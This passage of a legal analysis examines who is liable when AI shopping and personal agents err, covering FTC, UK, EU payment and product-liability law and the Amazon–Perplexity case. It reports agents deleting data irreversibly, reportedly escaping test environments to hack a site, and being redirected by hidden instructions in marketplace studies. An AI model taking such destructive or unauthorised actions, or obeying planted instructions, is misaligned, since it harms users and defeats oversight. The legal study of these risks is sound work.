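Suppose a retailer's agent wrongly cancels one order in every thousand. The injury may be substantial, because the FTC can add up small losses across many people. Customers can't easily avoid a cancellation they don't know about. But the retailer could argue that the agent also makes service faster and cheaper for everyone else, and the FTC would have to weigh that benefit. A business therefore has more room to defend an imperfect agent against a claim of unfairness than against a claim of deception. The retailer would have more trouble if the agent told customers with canceled orders that their orders were on the way, because that statement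 could be deceptive.

American courts held businesses responsible for outside sales staff well before AI agents existed. In *FTC v. Stefanchik* (2009), a federal appeals court upheld a judgment against the seller of a property investment course for false claims made by a telemarketing firm it had hired. A retailer that buys its AI sales agent from a software company would find it hard to argue that its case is different.

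The penalties are weaker than in Britain, however. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5 alone. Consumers can't sue under the section either, though most states have their own consumer laws that allow private claims.

FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson has said that existing law should be enough for now. In April 2026, he told lawmakers that the FTC would use its current powers against deceptive AI claims and AI-facilitated fraud, but should not become an overarching regulator of the technology (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). He spoke about agents more directly at a Reuters event on 25 September, saying that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reports that Ferguson criticised companies for describing agents as if they were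 people, which he saw as a way to avoid liability for results the companies had caused.

Ferguson had been more protective of toolmakers two years earlier. In September 2024 the FTC announced a settlement with Rytr, a company whose AI writing assistant could generate customer reviews. The FTC said some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews that potentially contained false information. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented. He argued that unfairness required proof of substantial injury that consumers could not avoid. He also argued that the FTC was stretching its authority by penalising a developer because other people could use a general-purpose tool to deceive, and he feared that such cases would discourage innovation. Under his leadership, the FTC set aside the order at the end of 2025.

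Ferguson's two positions can be reconciled because in both he placed responsibility on whoever directs the tool. A business that uses Rytr to write fake reviews would be liable, as would a business that tells an agent to mislead its customers. In 2024 he argued against holding the company that made the tool responsible, and in 2026 he argued that a company using an AI tool can't blame the software.

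Neither argument fully covers an agent that does something nobody told it to do. Air Canada, for example, had not instructed its chatbot to invent a refund policy. Ferguson's comparison with a tool that follows instructions adds little in that case, but the deception test can still apply because it depends on what customers were told and whether that was likely to mislead them.

The FTC has nevertheless shown some interest in toolmakers. Zweifel-Keegan describes reports of a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The investigation reportedly covers their safety controls and incidents in which agents acted outside the test environments meant to contain them. In one, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. This differs from the Rytr case because OpenAI was running the agents itself. An investigation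 does not establish that anyone broke the law, or that Ferguson has abandoned his view of a developer's duty when a customer misuses its product.

Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need permanent records of who authorised a task, what the agent had permission to do and what limits applied, and calls this a de facto federal standard. That is too strong, because a remark at a conference creates no legal duty to keep records. Keeping them is still sensible for a business that may have to explain a bad decision to the FTC.

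### What remains of the autonomy defence

A trader that blames its agent's autonomy is usually explaining how the breach happened, but liability under consumer law rarely depends on that. If a shop's agent gives a customer the wrong price, the customer needs to show what the agent said and that the shop was using it. Whether the error came from the model, the instructions or an outdated database is a matter for the shop and its suppliers. This is also reasonably fair, because the shop chose to use the agent, benefits from it and can switch it off.

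Autonomy can matter more under laws that depend on intention. Zweifel-Keegan cites testimony by Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, that American hacking laws are poorly suited to agents because the main one applies only when a person accesses a computer intentionally. If a company's agent breaks into a system against the company's wishes, the company may therefore be able to argue that it did not intend the access. That argument would not help it if the same agent misled a customer.

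The CMA's comparison with an employee and Ferguson's comparison with a tool lead to the same answer in ordinary cases, but they could lead to different answers if an agent did something far outside its job. Employers are not always liable for what employees do on their own account, so a business whose refund agent began selling customers fake insurance might argue that the agent was no longer acting for it. This argument is harder to make under the tool comparison, because a tool does not act on its own account. A court would probably reject the argument anyway if customers had dealt with the agent on the company's website and had every reason to think that it spoke for the company.

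Holding the trader responsible leaves its suppliers' duties largely unsettled. A supplier that offers an agent directly to the public is itself a trader. The CMA explained that the provider of a product like Muse must not mislead people about it or leave out key information, and that the terms and conditions must be fair. These duties cover the provider's relationship with its own users. A supplier that sells only to other businesses may have no such relationship with the people its agent talks to.

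The supplier could still be liable for its own claims. In a proposed policy statement, the FTC argued that AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they distorted their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological purposes. The International Center for Law & Economics examined what the major AI companies tell consumers and doubted that the FTC would have a viable case. Similarly, a deception case against the supplier of an unreliable sales agent would be easy to make if the supplier had promised perfect accuracy, but much harder if it had warned its customers to check the agent's answers.

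EU law might cover some suppliers in another way, because the Directive's definition of a trader includes anyone acting in a trader's name or on its behalf. A company that runs a shop's entire customer service, including its agent, could meet that definition. A developer that only supplies the model is much less likely to. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would require brands to ensure that the influencers they hire comply with the rules, which is close to what the CMA expects of a business that buys an agent. In both cases the trader has the duty to check, and the consumer gains no new claim against the developer.

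This matters most when many small businesses buy the same agent. Suppose 400 online shops use one supplier's agent, and after an update it starts wrongly telling customers that they can't return sale items. Each shop has misled its customers and is responsible for putting things right. None of them wrote the update, and most couldn't have detected the fault before a customer complained. The CMA could pursue the shops one at a time or ask the supplier to correct the agent, which would fix the problem for everyone much sooner. But if the supplier made no false claims and never dealt with consumers, it may not have broken consumer law. The shops would have to recover their losses under their contracts with the supplier, and those contracts may limit what it has to pay.

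## What protects a consumer whose own agent buys, cancels or agrees to things?

The rules against misleading customers give Mara little protection when her own agent buys from an airline. The airline displayed the right date and price and sold exactly the ticket the agent ordered. She could still argue that the contract does not bind her, that she never authorised the payment, or that the agent's supplier owed her a better service.

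### The claim against the airline

American law covered contracts made by software before AI agents existed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that 49 of the 50 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law on electronic contracts. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without an individual reviewing what it does, which covers anything from automated stock ordering to Mara's agent. Two such programs can make a binding contract even if no person looks at it.

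UETA also lets people undo some transactions made by mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum takes this to mean that individuals can avoid an agent's transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. But the wording of section 10 is narrower. It covers an error that an individual makes while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, such as a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a website. In Mara's case, her own agent made the error. She could reply that if the agent's actions count as hers for making the contract, its errors should count as hers too. But her agent clicked past the summary that most airline websites show before payment, which was an opportunity to correct the date.

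European and British rules have a similar effect. Online sellers must give customers a way to find and correct input errors before ordering, and a British customer who did not get one can usually cancel the contract. A better-known rule lets customers withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days. If the agent had ordered running shoes in the wrong size, Mara could have sent them back without explaining whose mistake it was. This right does not cover air travel, but American rules have long required airlines to offer either a free 24-hour hold or free cancellation within 24 hours on tickets booked at least a week ahead. These cooling-off rights suit agents' purchases unusually well because nobody has to prove what went wrong, though they help only customers who notice the mistake in time.

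The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024, deals more directly with unexpected actions. It is a template that has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system. But the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. Mara may meet the first condition, but she would fail the second because plenty of people want to fly on 5 April and the airline had no reason to suspect that she didn't. She would have a good case if the agent had bought 40 seats on one flight in her name.

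In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal also looked for knowledge of the mistake. A trading program had sold cryptocurrency at roughly 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The court asked what the programmer knew when writing the program, found that the programmer did not know of any mistake by the other side, and held that the contracts stood. That method works for software that follows fixed rules, but it is much less useful for an agent that chooses its own steps, because its programmers may never have thought about flights.

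So the ticket is probably binding, and the airline can keep the money.

### The claim against the payment firm

In the United Kingdom and the EU, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the payment firm. The firm must promptly refund an unauthorised payment. It can make the customer bear up to £35 or 50 euros of the loss, or all of it if the customer was grossly negligent with their security details.

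Suppose Mara's bank asked her to approve the payment on her phone. She would have seen the airline's name and the amount, because European rules tie the approval to both, but probably not the date of travel. The check protects her if her agent pays the wrong company or the wrong amount, but not if it buys the wrong thing from the right company.

The consumer has a better argument if the agent used a stored card and she approved nothing. "Fix my trip" is vague consent to spend 640 euros. The firm has to prove that she authorised the payment, and a record showing that someone used her card is not necessarily enough. The firm would answer that she connected the card to let the agent pay for things, and that sharing her security details broke its terms. The rules were not written for software that decides what to buy, so either side could win.

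American law is harsher on consumers. Under Regulation E, which covers debit cards and bank transfers, a transfer is unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The official commentary adds that a customer who gives a relative or colleague access to an account is fully liable if that person exceeds their authority, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) argues that, under the regulation, sharing a password shifts liability to the customer. That seems right if an agent misunderstands an errand, but it is less convincing if a criminal takes control of the agent, because the customer never gave the criminal any authority.

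Mara would therefore probably lose against the payment firm too. Her complaint is about the ticket, and payment law mostly protects people from payments they did not agree to make.

### The claim against the agent provider

The agent provider sold Mara a digital service, so it is a trader and she is its consumer. The EU's 2019 directive on digital content and services requires such a service to match its description and do what people can reasonably expect of similar services. This is close to an outcome duty, and it can apply even if the consumer provides personal data instead of paying. During a subscription, the provider generally has to prove that the service met these requirements. Mara could demand a repair or a price reduction, or end the contract. The directive leaves compensation for the ticket to national law, and some countries excuse a provider that can show it was not at fault.

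Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a consumer has to treat an agent either as digital content, which must be of satisfactory quality and fit for its purpose, or as a service, which must be performed with reasonable care and skill. An agent has features of both. The provider would prefer to call it a service, because the provider could then defend itself by showing how carefully it had tested the agent. The quality rules for digital content also generally apply only if the consumer paid, so the user of a free agent has less protection.

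A human travel agent who booked the wrong day would plainly have done the job badly, and it is hard to see why a company that advertises trip booking should be held to a lower standard, though one wrong booking does not prove that its agent is substandard. The stronger complaint is that the agent was designed so that it could buy a non-refundable ticket without asking first. The Future of Privacy Forum lists confirmation prompts, alerts and spending limits among the precautions that providers already take, so the provider can't claim they were unknown. If Mara did see a prompt with the date on it and pressed "confirm", she would probably lose. The agent's log would show whether she did, and the provider probably holds that log.

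Providers also try to limit their liability through their terms. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a term putting all responsibility on the user may be unenforceable in the United States if a court finds it unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. But American software companies can often disclaim implied warranties and cap damages. Under EU and British law, a provider can't contract out of the basic quality rules for consumers, and other terms must be fair.

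On these facts, Mara should recover the cost of the ticket from the agent provider, provided that her request or her existing bookings made the right date reasonably clear. Contract law can compensate her even though her loss is purely financial. She does not have to find out whether the model, the connector or the sub-agent caused the mistake, because the provider promised her the whole service. If she had installed a free open-source agent on her own computer, there might be no trader to claim against, and she would probably bear the loss.

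### Warnings that no person reads

Mara's agent made an unintentional mistake. Sellers can also influence an agent on purpose, and consumer law is less well prepared for that. In The Regulatory Review, the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher describe how advertising rules, mandatory disclosures and trademark law assume a human buyer. For example, a lender must state the cost of credit so that a borrower can see it and reconsider. If an agent reads the figure and signs anyway, the lender has complied without the borrower learning the cost.

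Rules against manipulative design have a similar weakness because they depend on the effect on the average consumer. A false claim that only two rooms remain could hurry an agent into booking, and a court would probably treat the agent's decision as its user's. The rules are harder to apply to text that is invisible to people but tells agents to prefer a certain hotel, because the average consumer would never see it. But an agent might actually read the terms and conditions. Bartholomew and Becher expect agents to cope with fake reviews and impenetrable small print better than people do, so some disclosures could become more useful.

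*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), by Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, tested what influences AI models' purchases in a mock online shop called ACES. Each page showed eight products, and the researchers randomly varied their positions, prices, ratings, reviews and labels to measure how each affected the model's choice. Every model was more likely to choose products in the top row, but the effect of the column differed between models. The models were less likely to choose products labelled "sponsored" and more likely to choose those endorsed by the platform. In a further test, an AI system acting for a seller made small changes to the product's description, which in some cases led to large gains in market share.

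The advertising label worked, perhaps better than it does on people. The endorsement is more worrying because the shop decides which products get it.

Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated whole markets, with 100 customer agents dealing with 300 business agents. When searching was easy, the best models came close to the best possible result for their customers. But all the models strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, which made replying quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as making a better offer. Some sellers also used fake credentials, invented popularity and instructions hidden in messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these, but with GPT-4o, hidden instructions could redirect every payment to the dishonest seller.

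Both studies used models more than a year old, so the size of these effects has probably changed. Differences between models may matter for longer. A seller who discovers a popular model's weakness can exploit it with every customer who uses that model, whereas a dishonest salesperson has to persuade shoppers one by one. Anthropic's office marketplace suggested that those customers might not find out.

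### Whose interests the agent serves

The provider can influence the agent more easily than any seller can. The provider could take commission from certain shops, or favour its own. Bartholomew and Becher worry about this most where a dominant retailer controls the agent, since a biased algorithm is harder to detect than a biased salesperson. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that Amazon already has a feature called "Buy For Me" that orders from other merchants. The Forum thinks that charging for placement or favouring one's own goods could break competition and consumer law. But a company that discloses its commissions, and says nothing false about them, may not be breaking the law.

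Some scholars would therefore impose a duty of loyalty on the provider, like the one a lawyer owes a client. The provider would have to put the user's interests ahead of its own and could not take secret payments. The comparison has some force, because a personal agent has access to its user's messages and accounts and makes choices that the user can't easily check. Ordinary agency law already imposes such duties on people who act for others, but it does not straightforwardly apply here, since software can't owe a duty and the provider will usually say in its terms that it supplies a tool.

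The best-known criticism concerns a similar proposal for social media companies. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen argued that a company's directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, so a duty to users would either conflict with the business model or mean very little. That objection is strongest against agents that are free to use and funded by advertising, and weaker where users pay a subscription. Loyalty to users can also harm other people, as it did when agents held every room in the hotel while they compared prices.

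A narrower rule seems more workable. It would bar a provider from letting a payment change what its agent recommends unless the user has agreed to it. Investigators could test this by giving the agent the same errand with and without the commission and comparing the results. The disclosure rule in the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act goes some way towards this, but it relies on users to read another notice and click another button. Neither rule would have helped Mara, because her agent booked the wrong day through carelessness, not because someone paid it to.

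### Who deploys a personal agent?

The British regulators' position seems to settle who is responsible. KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* reports the key sentence of the DRCF's joint statement of 30 October 2026: an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it".

For a shop's customer service agent, that organisation is the shop. But Mara put her agent to use herself, under her own authority, and she isn't an organisation. The regulators most plausibly mean the agent provider, which runs the service, decides what the agent may do without asking and can withdraw it. The airline doesn't fit, because it never chose the agent. A developer that only supplies the model doesn't fit either, although one that offers its own agent to the public would also be the agent provider.

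The regulators' next document, a letter to ministers that the DRCF (2026) published on 16 November, was clearer about this. It sets out expectations for "firms bringing these products to market", a phrase that covers agent providers without calling them deployers. KBY Technologies, which relied on two published accounts of the letter, reports that firms must meet their legal obligations before launch, keep users in control, and deal with the risks of fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations. Some developers had not talked to the regulators early or openly. The letter also covers banks and telecoms companies that make deals with agent providers. The banks and telecoms companies still have duties to their customers when those customers act through agents.

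The letter creates no new rule, by KBY Technologies' own account, so the site overstates its effect in saying that it "moves liability to the deployer". The letter doesn't give Mara a new claim, and it does not specify whom the regulators would address if volunteers published an agent as free software and she ran it herself.

Among the four regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has gone furthest in saying when an agent provider needs permission to operate. It published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 24 November, the day Muse launched in the United Kingdom. A company may need authorisation once its agent goes beyond giving information to moving money, arranging loans or making investment decisions (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). This applies even if the company calls itself a technology provider. Some products will need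 authorisation at launch, and others may need it later as they gain new abilities.

This is impact-based regulation, because what the agent does with people's money determines whether the firm needs authorisation first. It could help consumers, since customers of authorised firms can often take complaints to the free Financial Ombudsman Service instead of a court. It is less certain that the ombudsman would consider a complaint about a wrong travel date, because that mistake has little to do with the payment.

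Banks also have to prepare for customers' agents. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), they should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do and where the customer can get help. The FCA also asked them to consider whether to accept payment instructions from an agent and what liabilities they would take on if they did. A regulated firm is responsible for AI that another company supplied, as it is under consumer law. According to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026), the FCA gave examples of good and poor practice on 30 November and said that agents need clear limits.

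Clear limits on an agent's authority are hard to build. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises the Mills Review, a report for the FCA, as saying that consumers must be able to give agents authority that is "bounded, revocable, verifiable". Firms would need to verify the identity of both the person and the agent. The United Kingdom has no definition of agent identity, and the review warns that companies could develop standards that don't work together. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) says the FCA plans a framework covering identity, delegated authority and accountability. If Mara could have given her agent permission to buy one flight, on 4 May, for up to 700 euros, an airline system that checked the permission would have refused the ticket. Her bank couldn't have done this check because it never sees the date.

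### Banks and shops that refuse agents

Some companies keep agents out. International Business Times UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (2026) reports that American banks are restricting agents' access over concerns about security, unauthorised transactions and liability for payments. Beliūnas names JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley, and adds that some of the banks are also helping to design an official access route for Meta's agent. So the banks probably object to agents that log in with a customer's password, not to all agents. Retailers and airlines are divided too. KBY Technologies, citing The Register, says that Walmart admits outside agents through its own gateway, while United Airlines bans transactions by unauthorised bots.

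The main court case is Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over Comet, whose assistant was harder to block because it did not identify itself as an agent. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out while the case continued.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that order on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) explained that the hacking law punishes whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user's browser fetches Amazon's pages on the user's own machine. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's. Amazon argued that Perplexity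 should answer for the assistant's choices because Perplexity's servers direct them, but the court concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant's help.

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes the ruling as giving AI developers some protection. How much depends on the technology, because the court relied heavily on the fact that Comet runs on the user's machine. A court might rule differently on an agent that visits websites from its provider's own servers. The court decided only whether Amazon was likely to win under the hacking laws. It did not decide who pays when an assistant buys the wrong thing, and Perplexity could not use the ruling as a general defence to a claim by its own customer.

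Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, but MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Amazon can still set rules for its site through its terms of service. Amazon turned to contract law on 21 September, when it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The case is now back in the district court, and no court has yet decided whether Amazon's terms can keep Perplexity's assistant off its site.

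Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Meta had refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that the agent can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon also objected that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages. That objection is more about Amazon's business than its customers' safety, particularly as Amazon sells its own agents.

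Muse users saw a message that the agent's access violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". If the user is the one who accesses the shop, the user may also be the one who breaks its rules, even though the provider decided whether the agent would identify itself. A shopper could lose her account over a choice she did not make and may not have known about.

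## Does the EU's new product liability law cover damage an agent does through other services?

Mara's best claim over the ticket depended on her contract with the agent provider. A product liability claim doesn't require a contract. A person injured by an exploding kettle can sue the manufacturer even if someone else bought the kettle and the manufacturer was careful. The EU has had a law like this since 1985, but lawyers disagreed for years about whether it covered software.

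The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), explicitly covers software. One of its aims is to give claimants "the same level of protection irrespective of the technology involved", which is close to a definition of impact-based regulation.

The new rules apply to products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a recent correction moved the date forward by one day. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. An agent launched in November 2026 would start under the old law, but after a substantial software update it would count as a new product from the day of the update. Providers update their agents often, so many will probably not stay under the old law for long.

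A directive also needs national legislation, and many countries are late. In August, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since passed its law, which *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) describes as the first comprehensive revision of German product liability rules since 1989. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks late (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Austria had no government bill in parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Northern Ireland must also adopt the Directive, although the rest of the United Kingdom need not (CMS, *Transposition Time*).

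These delays matter because people generally can't rely on a directive itself against a private company. In a country that missed the deadline, a claimant would have to use the existing national law, which courts must read in line with the Directive as far as they can, or sue the state for the delay.

### The agent and its parts

Under the Directive, software, including AI systems, is a product whether it runs on the user's own device or on a company's servers for a monthly fee. Information is not a product, and the EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old law in 2021, when it held that bad advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A company whose chatbot gives bad advice may try the same argument, but it would be a weak answer to Mara's claim over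 her archive, because the software deleted the photographs itself.

A product's components are the tangible or intangible items integrated into it or inter-connected with it. They include "related services", which are digital services the product needs to perform one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. The model inside Mara's agent is almost certainly a component, since the agent can do nothing without it. A connector supplied by the agent provider is probably one too.

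The manufacturer is liable for defective components within its control. It has control if it adds the component itself, or authorises or consents to someone else adding it. It also keeps control of the product for as long as it can supply updates, which is the whole working life of an agent that runs on the provider's servers. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software or a related service within its control, or from a missing safety update. If a new version of the model makes an agent start deleting files, the provider can't defend itself by showing that the agent worked properly at launch.

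### When an agent is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. The test depends on what the public at large may expect, so Mara's hopes for her agent don't matter. The test also concerns safety, not usefulness. If an agent never finds a cheap flight, its provider may have breached the contract, but that failure doesn't make the agent defective.

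A court must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, including some careless use. The European Parliament and Council gave the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. A vague request such as "tidy my accounts" is surely at least as foreseeable. A warning alone does not make an unsafe product safe, so a line under the chat box saying that AI can make mistakes would not protect the provider.

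Two factors in the test apply well to agents. The court must consider any ability the product has to learn after it goes on sale, and the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it. Suppose a family asks an agent to reduce its heating bill, and the agent uses a connector to turn off the thermostat in January. The pipes burst and ruin the floor. The thermostat carried out the command correctly, but the agent's provider had offered it for controlling such devices and should have considered how they could damage a house. The floor is property, so the family would have a good claim even though the damage came through another company's service.

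### Whom an injured person can sue

The main defendant is the manufacturer, which can be the company that developed the product or one that put its own name on it. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable even if it was not at fault and bought the technology elsewhere. Mara could therefore sue her agent provider without knowing which model it uses.

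She could also sue the manufacturer of a defective component, such as the model developer or the connector's maker. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she could sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If no such company can be found, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month. The same applies to an online marketplace only if the average consumer would think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was supplying the product. None of these companies can use its terms and conditions to exclude or cap what it owes her.

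The company that stored Mara's photographs is not on this list, because it supplied neither the agent nor any part of it. It would be liable only for a defect in its own software. When Cursor's agent wiped PocketOS's database, Railway had no grace period for deletions made through its software interface. A private customer who lost photographs because a storage service had no such grace period could argue that the service itself was unsafe.

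### Which losses count

The Directive covers three kinds of damage, and only individuals can claim for them. The first is death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health. The second is damage to property, unless the owner used it exclusively for work. The third, which is new, is the destruction or corruption of data that the owner did not use for professional purposes. Januschewsky points out that the Directive also drops the old 500-euro deduction from property damage claims.

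The law protects data less than other property. A laptop used for both work and family life is covered, but a file used for both is not. The European Parliament and Council chose the stricter rule for data to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. A self-employed florist who kept wedding pictures for her website in the same archive as her holiday photographs might be compensated only for losing the holiday photographs.

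Pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. These limits exclude most of what agents are known to have done so far. PocketOS is a company, and the deleted data belonged to its business. A motorist who lost a booking as a result lost only money or time. Scott Shambaugh, whom the agent MJ Rathbun attacked online, could claim only if the attack had caused a medically recognised injury.

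### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This would be very difficult for Mara on her own, because the agent provider holds most of the records. But once she brings a plausible claim, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The provider may have to compile the evidence, and the court can require it in a form she can understand. Reed Smith expects this to be a significant change in countries where litigants have had little access to each other's documents.

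The duty to disclose evidence applies only to defendants, and the Directive leaves disclosure by other companies to national law. If Mara sues only the agent provider, she may not be able to get the sub-agent's records, which would give her a practical reason to sue the sub-agent's provider as well. A court also cannot order anyone to disclose exchanges between agents if nobody recorded them.

The Directive also tells courts when to presume things in the claimant's favour. A court must presume that a product was defective if:

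- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, which can include a legal duty to keep logs;
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

If the claimant has established the defect, and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must presume that one caused the other.

If proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, the court also presumes a defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The European Parliament and Council had AI in mind, and a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works or even how its workings make the case harder to prove. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions with evidence.

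This last presumption helps claimants more in some countries than in others. Some national courts normally require a high degree of certainty, so showing that something is "likely" is much easier. In Ireland, civil claimants already need to show only that something is more likely than not, so the difference is small. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties", and that courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows it.

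### Mara's archive

Suppose Mara lives in a country with the new law and her agent reached the market after the starting date. Her photographs are covered because she did not use them for work. The Directive does not require the data to have been on her own computer, or the deletion to have happened on the provider's systems. It also covers the cost of recovering data, so the 1,200 euros she spent on restoring the archive counts. If she had kept a free backup, or the storage company had restored the photographs at no charge, she would have had no material loss. Any compensation for distress would depend on national law.

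The provider's best argument is that deleting files is part of tidying an account. But few people would expect an agent tidying an account to destroy a private photo archive without clearly asking for approval, and an agent that can do so lacks an obvious safeguard. A court might call the deletion an obvious malfunction and presume the defect. If the provider persuaded the court otherwise, Mara could still argue that the defect was likely and that the system's complexity made it excessively difficult to prove.

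As with her contract claim, she doesn't have to trace the mistake, because the provider is liable for the model, the software around it and any connector it supplied. Its liability for the sub-agent is less certain. If she had approved a clear message naming the archive, the court could reduce her compensation or refuse it. Otherwise, she should recover the 1,200 euros from the agent provider.

### The flight and the hotel

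Under the Directive, Mara can't recover the 640 euros she lost on the flight, because the agent did not injure her or damage her property or data by buying the ticket. She can't add the loss to her claim for the deleted archive either, because the deletion did not cause the bad booking. The result might be different if the agent had made her miss the flight by corrupting a private file that contained a valid ticket, because the Directive covers material losses that result from damage to data.

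The hotel can't claim under the Directive because it is a company and because its lost bookings are pure economic loss, which the Directive doesn't cover. The second reason would also defeat a claim by an individual who owned the hotel directly. The Directive leaves other claims under national law intact, so the hotel could, for example, still sue for defamation.

This limit exists partly because manufacturers would have trouble predicting or insuring the total financial losses from a defect. A faulty agent might cost a million people a few euros each, and their losses might cause further losses to businesses that depend on them. Contract law also already covers many financial losses between a company and its customers. But the limit is awkward for agents, because so much of what they do is buying, cancelling and posting. Unlike a kettle manufacturer, who is liable for the main danger of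 kettles, an agent provider escapes liability under this law for some of the most likely harms. ActuIA notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses from AI agents, and the Directive would not change that.

The Sveriges riksdag summary describes the cost of lost or corrupted data as a form of pure economic loss, but the Swedish bill would still compensate it. Mara's archive is covered because legislators made an exception for private data, and they could make another for mistaken purchases.

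### Connectors and sub-agents chosen at run time

Mara's agent found the sub-agent during the errand, so it was not part of the product when she subscribed. It can probably still be a component, since the definition includes anything inter-connected with the product and does not require the connection to exist by a particular time. It is less likely to be a related service, because an agent that loses one sub-agent can usually carry on with another.

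Control is the harder issue. According to the European Parliament and Council, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or not prohibiting it. A provider whose agent can choose from an open directory of sub-agents would argue it had done no more than that.

But the manufacturer also has control if it makes the connection itself. Here the provider's software searched the directory, chose a sub-agent and gave it the job. The passage about technical possibility makes sense when a television owner plugs in another company's speaker, but much less when the television itself finds and connects to the speaker. The provider's reading would also give it a reason not to vet sub-agents, since vetting and approving them would make it liable. The better view is that the provider is responsible for sub-agents that its software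 selects. If Mara had found a connector and installed it herself, the provider would have a much stronger defence. No court has decided either point under the new rules.

The provider could be liable even if a court disagreed about control. Suppose Mara's agent asks a sub-agent to remove duplicate photographs, and the sub-agent treats files with the same name as duplicates. Cameras reuse file names, so it deletes hundreds of different pictures. The sub-agent's method may be fine for folders where every name is unique. But the court must consider how other products are likely to affect the main agent, and it could find the main agent defective for delegating an irreversible job without checking the method. Reed and colleagues list untrustworthy sub-agents among the known risks of this technology, so the provider would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. The sub-agent's part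 in the damage would not reduce what the provider owes Mara.

### Agents that work as designed but choose badly

An agent with no bugs can follow its instructions and still make a harmful choice. The Directive's preamble appears to cover this case by keeping a manufacturer liable when it gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. Read literally, this would make the provider liable for any unexpected behaviour that causes damage of a kind the Directive covers.

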